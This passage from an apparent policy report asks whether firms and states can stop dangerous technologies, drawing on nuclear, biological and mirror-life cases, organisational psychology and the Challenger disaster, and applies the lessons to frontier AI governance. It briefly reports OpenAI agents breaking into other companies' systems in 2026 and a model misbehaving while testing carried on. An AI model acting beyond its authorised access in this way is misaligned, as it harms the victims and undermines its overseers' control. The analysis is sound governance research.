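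Accidents help sustain opposition. Opponents still cite the Fukushima disaster and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, but AI Impacts cannot tell how much such events caused the opposition and how much they merely gave opponents good examples to cite. The public also cannot be counted on to draw a particular lesson from an accident. Chernobyl was a strong argument for better reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument against having any reactors at all.

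### Who would have gained

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies cannot charge for. Having COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from them. So although society gave up hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, AI Impacts cannot say whether the temptation to any particular actor was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It was probably not negligible, since drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and some public bodies exist to create these kinds of benefits.

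A second difficulty, which matters more for a company deciding whether to stop, is that the people who said no in the nuclear and vaccine cases were mostly not the people who would have made money. Legislators and safety regulators stopped the electricity companies, and ethics boards kept the drug companies from running faster trials. These cases are therefore good evidence that a society can hold back a technology some of its members want, but poor evidence that an organisation can restrain itself.

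Geoengineering comes closer. A large country that suffers from global warming could pay for it alone and would keep a good share of the benefit, yet none has done so. But the damage from warming is not yet very severe, and geoengineering would take effect within months or years, so such a country loses little by waiting. For that reason, AI Impacts finds it unsurprising that no country has deployed geoengineering, but it finds the lack of research much harder to explain.

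### A longer list of paths not taken

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, covers a much wider range of cases. Some are long delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. For centuries hardly anybody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas also includes most of the 30 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began.

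Maas's list is long, but much of it is not the kind of restraint this report is about. The sawmill builders held back because they wrongly believed a law required it, the nuclear-powered aircraft was abandoned partly because of its cost, and quarrels within the French elite finally ended the hovertrain project. Maas acknowledges this, finding genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". In many others, the sponsors thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had.

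He nevertheless thinks people underestimate how often restraint occurs. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, while an unbuilt weapon gets a footnote at most. Some abandoned projects left no public record, and others involved technologies that people no longer realise were serious options. Historians can also explain away a refusal by assuming that the technology could never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it. These are fair points, but people can also overestimate restraint, since a government that cancels a failing project has every reason to call the decision responsible.

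Maas thinks the record justifies less pessimism about holding back AI, but it does not make him highly optimistic or provide "a blueprint for a reliable policy path". It also leaves open whether holding back AI would be good. The technologies that a single actor gave up tended to need long development, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. Often one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI.

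### Biologists who stopped their own work

Two cases from biology are closer to self-restraint, because the people who called a halt were the ones who wanted to do the research. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from viruses that can cause cancer. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until February 1975, when some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and set conditions for resuming work. Riskier experiments required stronger laboratory containment and bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines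 in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

The moratorium worked much as an if-then commitment is meant to. But the researchers had to wait only months, and they could expect to agree on terms for resuming at a meeting that was already planned. The people who judged the protections adequate were largely those who wanted to get back to work. Hardly anyone was losing money in the meantime, since Genentech, the first large company to grow out of the technique, was not founded until 1976.

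A few scientists hoped to make mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but all known organisms build their DNA from one form of its components and their proteins from one form of theirs. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, together worth nearly $4 million, for work to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European funders supported related research.

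In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work towards creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), warned that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses and many of the predators that control ordinary bacteria might not affect them either. Mirror bacteria could then spread as an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Engineering them to depend on a nutrient not found in nature would not make them safe, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and anyone who obtained the bacteria could remove it fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could protect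 only a fraction of what was at risk.

Most of the 38 were sceptical of the danger at first. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that two of them, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. Recipients of the 2019 money also backed the warning. The warning's backers did not have to give up much. Adamala and colleagues want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make long-lasting drugs and chemists can produce them without bacteria. The proposed ban covers research aimed at creating a mirror organism and a few late steps towards one, such as making a complete mirror genome.

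By 2026 the informal halt seemed to be holding. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that scientists had scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects and that several American funders had ruled out paying for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not declared one. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms. However, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a living mirror cell, and they expect that some scientists may pursue this despite the risks.

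Governments have only begun to back the scientists. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal money for a broad class of dangerous experiments that includes creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. According to a footnote, stopping the work everywhere in the United States, including in privately funded laboratories, would take further legislation. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations for other governments. Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists Chenli Liu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also signed the 2024 warning, as one of the group's leaders.

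Kalra and colleagues go further and advise the United States to adopt unilateral restraint by promising never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. As in the extreme version of Carlsmith's example, a second country with mirror bacteria would add to the danger without protecting itself from the first.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions the premise. He told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Those who accept the premise disagree about where to stop. Many regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins, as a crucial step towards a mirror cell, while others want one for making drugs. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, argues against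 drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk.

Mirror bacteria are the best example here of researchers giving up their own ambition because of a danger to everyone, but no one can make them yet. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, still estimated that they were 10 to 30 years away. The scientists gave up a distant goal that had a few million dollars in funding. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to offer no substantial benefit to anyone, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

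### How AI differs

Frontier AI resembles the technologies that people find hard to give up more than it resembles mirror bacteria. Its profits are easy to capture. AI Impacts expected the value of AI to be easier to collect than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, a sum that now looks small. A frontier developer can also sell each model while it works on the next, rather than waiting for the end of a long programme. The biologists could give up mirror bacteria and keep the useful molecules. Grace hopes that narrow AI systems for medicine can similarly provide many of the benefits that people want from more dangerous systems. But frontier developers sell general-purpose models, and the same model that helps a chemist can help to build its successor.

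Disapproval held back geoengineering research while few people worked on it and few careers depended on it. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could have the same effect on AI, which already has an enormous literature and a large workforce. Enforcement is also harder, because inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a powerful model may look just like one updating a search engine. Blocking sales might not slow AI as it slowed nuclear power, since a developer can learn a great deal from a model it uses only internally.

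AI may also leave much less room for error. The danger from nuclear waste is roughly proportional to the number of plants, so a policy that prevents nine plants out of ten prevents most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, preventing nine systems out of ten might achieve very little. AI Impacts concludes that norms and regulation as successful as those for nuclear power would then be inadequate. A single mirror bacterium could also cause a worldwide catastrophe, so opponents of the research want to stop it several steps before anyone could make one. AI developers do not have that margin, as OpenAI was already training Astra when it realised how dangerous the model might be.

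Some of the mechanisms could still apply to AI. AI Impacts thinks the world would be much safer if people regarded building AI in defiance of regulations as villainous, much as they would regard infecting trial participants without permission. A body with no share in the profits could decide on the safety of AI, as happens in medicine. Both the public attitude and the safety body would have to come largely from outside the developers.

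### Whether slowing down is futile

Some people think slowing AI is pointless, even if it is possible, because others will soon build the same thing. Grace quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He argued that even if every powerful actor held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software also stopped worldwide.

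Grace replies that even a temporary delay is worth having, and she suspects that people dismiss delays because they cannot last forever. In an extra year, safety researchers would get more work done, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind, as it did about covid in February 2020, and demand more time. She also doubts that a year or two is the limit, because regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer.

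Grace also thinks slowing AI would take less skill and agreement than people assume. Regulators who do not understand a technology often slow it down unintentionally, since it is much easier to obstruct something complicated than to make it work. Many countries with different cultures have arrived at similar rules on risky technologies, which she takes as a sign that ideas about caution spread between countries. China, for example, imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human babies.

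These replies work better against the claim that delay is worthless than against the claim that it is unachievable. Clumsy regulation might slow the sale of AI products without affecting developers' internal research, which carries some of the worst risks. National rules also differ more than Grace suggests, as the French and Italian policies on nuclear power show. The punishment in the gene-editing case came after the babies were born. That may deter the next scientist, but punishment would come too late for a technology that could do irreversible harm the first time.

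In December 2022, Grace also guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories to take the danger seriously would produce a decent slowdown. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly called for outside bodies that could slow the whole field, but have continued to build more capable models. Their leaders may be less worried than she had in mind. But the long delays in her examples came mostly from regulators and widespread disapproval, which a worried chief executive cannot bring about alone.

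## Weapons programmes that were stopped or dismantled

A government with a secret weapons programme has no regulator above it, unlike an electricity or drug company, so if the programme ends, the government has usually ended it itself. South Africa dismantled the nuclear weapons it had built, and Sweden came close to building them before it stopped. The United States destroyed its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons and secretly expanded its own programme.

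### How often states have stopped

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 14 never got past exploring, seven launched a programme but had no weapon when he wrote, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Of those ten, only South Africa has dismantled its whole arsenal, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. States seem to give up much less often once they have the weapon, although those that got that far were probably also the ones that wanted it most.

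These counts depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's work, classes a state as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders look into acquiring them, or if it improves its abilities without a dedicated programme. It classes a state as pursuing them if the state has an active programme to get them or to become able to build them at short notice. Sweden could fit either description. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, often cited as having given up nuclear weapons, do not count as having possessed any, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil. Published summaries of Bleek's paper give the number of countries that launched programmes as either 16 or 17.

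Some of the abandoned programmes may never have aimed at a bomb. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, date Argentina's programme from 1968, when it opened a pilot plant for extracting plutonium, to 1990. But they find no enemy against whom Argentina wanted a bomb, and think it mainly wanted technological independence. Argentina is therefore probably not a case of restraint, since it seems not to have wanted a bomb.

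A count of countries that were able to build a bomb is more relevant here. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) finds that 31 countries had this ability, called nuclear latency, at some point between 1939 and 2012, and that 10 of them built a bomb. These 31 are not the same set as Bleek's. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) defines latency as having a working plant for enriching uranium or for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and counts 32 countries. About two-thirds of the countries that could build a bomb have not done so, but power stations also need enriched uranium, and some of these countries may never have been tempted to build a bomb.

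### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had six nuclear devices by 1989 and had begun a seventh. The devices used the simplest design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, estimates their force at 10 to 18 kilotons each, similar to the Hiroshima bomb. The programme cost less than 680 million rand (about $200 million) over ten years, according to Stumpf, an official of the state Atomic Energy Corporation who chaired the committee that dismantled the devices (Stumpf 1995).

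South Africa's government never planned to use its nuclear weapons in battle, because it expected massive retaliation. Under a strategy adopted in 1978, it would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If an attack threatened, for instance from the Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola, it would privately tell the United States or another power about the weapons. If nobody stepped in, it would announce them publicly or test one underground. It never went beyond the first of these steps.

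F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle South Africa's nuclear devices. He approved the plan in principle that November and confirmed it in writing on 26 February 1990, fifteen days after he released Nelson Mandela from prison. Stumpf explains that the outside threat had gone, which made the bombs superfluous and possibly a liability. He adds that there were now diplomatic advantages to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported that de Klerk gave similar reasons in public, citing the end of the Cold War and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops. Many suspect that the white government also did not want to leave a bomb to the African National Congress.

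South African engineers started dismantling the first nuclear device in July 1990, and a retired academic audited the work. They returned the last of the uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991. The government kept the dismantling secret until de Klerk told parliament about the programme in March 1993. An official of Armscor, the state arms company, said that it had wanted the weapons plant clean enough that the programme's existence could plausibly be denied (Nuclear Weapon Archive).

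The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had never before had to verify that a state had dismantled nuclear explosives, according to *South Africa* (1993), a report written the week after the announcement. By then South Africa said it had destroyed the drawings and software. That made it harder to start again, but the destruction of records also made it harder to account for the uranium, as South African History Online notes. Inspectors had to compare the natural uranium that had gone into the enrichment plant with everything that had come out over more than a decade. The waste alone filled more than 270 cylinders. It contained far more of the explosive isotope than the bomb material did, and nobody had measured it precisely. Although South Africa let inspectors go more or less anywhere, they took 21 months to reach a positive verdict on the uranium.

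South Africa's decision to dismantle its nuclear weapons has lasted more than three decades. A 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. However, the country kept a stock of highly enriched uranium and still had it in 2015, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

A developer that deleted a finished model's weights would be doing something similar to South Africa, and could do it in an afternoon, but proving it would be much harder. The IAEA could account for South Africa's uranium because uranium that enters a plant has to end up somewhere. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors who watched a developer delete its weights would not know whether a copy existed elsewhere. A developer would also have more reason to keep its model than South Africa had to keep its bombs, which earned no money and were meant for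 an enemy that had since withdrawn. A frontier model brings in revenue, and the developer still has rivals.

### Sweden's long postponement

Sweden spent more than twenty years preparing to build nuclear weapons but never built one. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the defence research agency and a government-controlled energy company agreed in 1949 to design the civilian nuclear programme so that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. The agency planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, and by 1958 scientists were confident that Sweden could build them. When Sweden gave up the plan in 1968, it still lacked a plant for extracting plutonium, a supply of heavy water for its reactors, and a finished way of delivering the bombs. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) estimates that Sweden could have produced weapons within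 a few years.

The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured building a Swedish nuclear bomb. His Social Democratic Party was split, and in 1956 he persuaded its board to put off the decision, arguing that the government did not yet know enough about the technology and that a Swedish bomb might upset disarmament talks. Both sides could accept the delay, because supporters could continue technical preparations while opponents gained time to organise. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and by 1961 he had privately concluded that a bomb would make Sweden less safe, but he kept postponing the decision. The National Security Archive's *INR's Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016) recounts that in the mid-1960s the head of the armed forces was still pressing for money for nuclear weapons research, and that American intelligence reports described Erlander's efforts to delay an answer.

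Meanwhile, support for a bomb among Swedes fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, and opposition rose from 36% to 69%. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. The United States sold enriched uranium cheaply on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. This made the reactors best suited to producing plutonium too expensive by comparison. Swedish officers also came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden in a war. By 1960 American policy was in fact to be ready to help, but Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government.

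From 1958 Sweden's parliament funded only "protection research", meaning work on defending the country against nuclear weapons. A party committee ruled out research aimed directly at making a bomb, but the defence agency went on studying weapons design. In *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, Jonter (2002) concludes that protection research served as cover for keeping open the option of building a bomb. Outsiders had little chance of noticing. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter's study around 2002, as the IAEA prepared to inspect Sweden's nuclear activities more broadly, thirty years after the work had ended.

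OpenAI's position in August 2026, with its largest planned training run on hold, was somewhat like Sweden's. Protection research could also become a cover for building dangerous AI, whether or not the developer intends it, because studying how a model might attack computers teaches a good deal about building one that can. But Erlander had twelve years to let opinion shift, and nobody was going to overtake Sweden in that time in a way that made the question pointless. A frontier developer that stops alone has perhaps four months before a competitor overtakes it.

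### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years. Nixon argued publicly that the effects of such weapons were unpredictable and might get out of control. His advisers also judged that they added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons, and that if the United States kept showing that they worked, poorer states might one day acquire them as a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

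The United States destroyed its stockpiles over the next three years and converted the factories, but continued to research defences. It did this without a treaty or inspectors. The best sign that it kept its word is indirect. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concludes that Soviet intelligence, which had strong reason to look, never found a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992.

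After Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme, the FBI and the army, which had already been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, used a double agent to claim that the programme was secretly continuing. The White House found out in early 1971 and the messages stopped that year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, does not think the messages caused the Soviet decision to break the Biological Weapons Convention. But he and Raymond Zilinskas accept in their history that the messages may have led to a large expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Unilateral restraint can encourage others only if they believe it is real, and one part of a government can destroy that belief without the rest knowing.

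When the United States gave up its biological weapons, other countries kept what they had learned from the programme. Almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in American work before 1969, and the Defense Department had carelessly published technical details of its bomblets. A company that abandons a dangerous line of AI research may likewise have already shown its rivals which research to pursue.

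Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public but give it to defenders resembles Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons but keep research on protection against them. Weapons and protection are fairly easy to separate in biology because a vaccine can't be used to attack, although testing one requires handling the disease. They are harder to separate with Mythos Preview, because the model Anthropic's partners received to defend their software could also have been used to attack it. Nixon also gave up something his advisers thought he could do without, which is much easier than giving up a company's best product.

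### The Soviet programme behind the treaty

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text, removing the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection and a ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, during these negotiations.

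The new programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Some belonged to the defence ministry, and others to the ministries of health and agriculture or to a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested and approved 13 agents. A small group of senior academicians, officers and military-industrial officials kept the programme going.

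The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for fourteen years.

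Exposure did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme. Western leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, while military officials routinely lied to him and the Politburo. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. He did neither, apparently thinking a decree would be enough. An agreement to let foreign inspectors into the military laboratories collapsed by 1996, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that three of them were still closed to outsiders. Western governments had more success with the civilian sites, where they gained access by paying to convert them to ordinary research.

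Stumpf concludes from South Africa's case that only a political leader can make a state give up such weapons. Yeltsin's failure suggests that the leader must also control the people who run the programme and be able to check on them. De Klerk gave written orders to a committee drawn from every body involved and appointed an auditor. A company board that votes to halt a line of research has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it hears about progress mainly from the staff it has told to stop.

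The Soviet biological weapons programme occupied dozens of buildings, and years of intelligence work still did not reveal its size. Research on AI algorithms would be easier to hide because it needs no conspicuous facilities, so any agreement on AI would probably depend heavily on insiders who are willing to talk and can do so safely.

### Why states stop

The most common explanation for nuclear restraint is that the state did not need the weapon. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister who thought a bomb would be "stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. It also quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, who said in 1974 that his country would not gamble its economy on a nuclear programme if it were satisfied with its conventional arms. Pakistan later built the bomb. An ally's protection can also remove the need, as it did for the Swedish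 officers. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to the political climate the United States created.

Outside pressure works less reliably. Sweden depended on American missiles and uranium, so the United States could threaten to withhold them. The United States had similar leverage over South Africa until it cut off reactor fuel that South Africa had already paid for. Stumpf thinks this pushed the South African government towards building nuclear weapons and left the United States with little influence. Suppliers of AI chips can similarly make a developer's supply depend on its conduct, but they lose that leverage once they cut the supply off.

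Cost mattered in Sweden, where three armed services were competing for one budget, but hardly at all in South Africa, whose programme was cheap. As for norms, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first "more signal than barrier", in the words of an essay carried by Bunk, because it lacked effective verification and several states with active programmes stayed out. Membership seems to make states without a programme less likely to start one, but states that already have one are, if anything, less likely to abandon it under the treaty regime.

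Few of these reasons apply directly to an AI company. If a company stops, nobody can guarantee that it will still have customers when it starts again. A government could offer something closer to a guarantee by protecting a company from competitors at home or by giving an ally access to its own models. Domestic opposition could also have an effect, though voters cannot remove a chief executive as Swedish voters could remove Erlander.

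### Keeping the ability

Every state that stopped kept some of what it had learned. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that truly irreversible disarmament is impossible, since anyone who has built a weapon from scratch can build it again. Levite describes many states as "hedging", or deliberately staying between pursuing the bomb and giving it up, and the practice continues. In January 2026 RSIS, a Singapore research school, reported that several countries were considering enriching their own uranium in case foreign supplies failed, although that need not mean that they want weapons.

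Latency makes it easier for a state to give up a programme because the state can readily restart it if things go wrong. For the same reason, latency makes a later bomb more likely. It may also act as a deterrent. Fuhrmann and Tkach offer preliminary evidence that countries able to build a bomb are less likely to become targets in military disputes. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) thinks this works best if a country can make bomb material, can convince others that it is not already building weapons, and has enough at stake to make its threat to build them believable. He considers Germany, Japan and the Netherlands well placed.

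An AI developer that paused could try something similar by offering to stay paused for as long as its rivals also paused. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down is close to this. But rivals would have to be able to tell that the developer had paused, and it would be giving up sales, whereas Germany loses no income by not having nuclear weapons. A developer that had kept a finished model's weights could also reverse its decision almost immediately, while Sweden would have needed a few years to produce its first weapons.

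## Why organisations find it hard to stop themselves

Even when no rival is close behind, a company that wants to stop an AI project can face the same difficulty Boris Yeltsin had with the Soviet biological weapons programme. The people who would have to stop a project have usually chosen it, built their careers on it or acquired shares in it, and researchers have described several ways this leads people to carry on too long.

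### Escalation of commitment

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company. Some of them chose which of two divisions should get extra research money, then learned how that division had performed. Others took over after somebody else had made the choice. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Those who had chosen a division and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the average in every other group was below $10 million. The business website Faster Than Normal points out that students who had inherited a failing division saw the same data, and differed only in not being responsible for the failure. Researchers call this effect escalation of commitment.

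Escalation of commitment is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, lists one failure and one mixed result. A later preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

Staw and Jerry Ross suggested giving later decisions about a project to people who did not make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* and found that it helped under some conditions. At an AI company, someone other than the executive who approved an expensive training run would decide whether a worrying test result is bad enough to end it. But Staw's students were deciding about a division that was visibly doing badly. A dangerous AI model may be a commercial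 success, in which case nothing in the accounts would prompt anyone to reconsider.

### Normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber rings that sealed it. Engineers had designed the joint so that gas would never damage the rings, but on the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, it did. They studied the damage, calculated that the ring still had a good safety margin, and approved more flights. Later flights brought more damage, and they accepted that too, since it was not much worse than the damage earlier flights had survived.

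The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process normalisation of deviance. She concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed the safety rules and that each step had looked reasonable to the people taking it. Many people had believed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. After so many approvals, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which they could not do with the data they had.

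NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because insulating foam had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before July 2026, when the company disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, lists warning signs from the two preceding months. Staff noticed some of them, dealt with the immediate fault and went on testing. Warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards, and the group is not neutral, though it took many of these details from OpenAI's own disclosures. Frontier developers are especially prone to this drift because each model is only a little more capable than the last. If a model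 misbehaves and nothing terrible follows, the next team can treat that as a precedent for carrying on.

### Who stays and who judges

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations come to consist of similar people, because people apply to places that suit them, employers pick applicants who fit in, and those who don't fit leave. In 1998 he and his colleagues tested this on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. They did not measure opinions about risk, but the same process should occur in a company whose purpose is to build powerful AI, since people who think nobody should build it are unlikely to apply for a job there. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the July break-in, and many other safety staff have left.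 Whatever their reasons, such departures can leave fewer people inside who would argue for a halt.

Those who remain have to judge the danger, and a stake in the answer affects how people read evidence. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident. Each volunteer guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then each pair tried to negotiate a settlement, one as claimant and the other as defendant. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the papers, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Learning the roles first also made the claimants' guesses much higher relative to the defendants'. The volunteers were biased even though they had good reason to be accurate, so an executive who sincerely tries to be objective may still underestimate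 a danger.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster, found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### The bomb project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that a project can continue after the reason for it has gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined it to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat already had doubts about being there, but he explains in an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*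 that he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds at that point. The others tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

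Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, explains why his colleagues stayed on the bomb project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait longer because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that speaking up would damage their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

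Secrecy prevented Rotblat's departure from influencing anyone. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, produced a file accusing him of spying. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anybody. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

Rotblat wrote four decades later, as a lifelong campaigner against nuclear weapons, and he could not question his colleagues about his decision at the time. But he does not flatter himself, and admits he cannot guarantee that he would behave any better in a similar situation.

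AI developers often say they have to build dangerous systems because a less careful rival would otherwise do so first. The Manhattan Project began out of a similar fear about Germany and continued after Germany surrendered, so removing competition may not be enough to make a developer stop. The comparison is imperfect because the war with Japan gave the scientists another reason to finish. Still, new reasons to continue are easy to find once thousands of people are working towards a goal. A developer that cites a rival to justify its work could say in advance what would show that this reason no longer holds, and who would then have to act.

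### Why organisations abandon AI projects

Organisations abandon AI projects quite often, but mostly not for ethical reasons. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 academic papers, press articles and industry reports and sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from people with a stake in the system, technical problems, changes within the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

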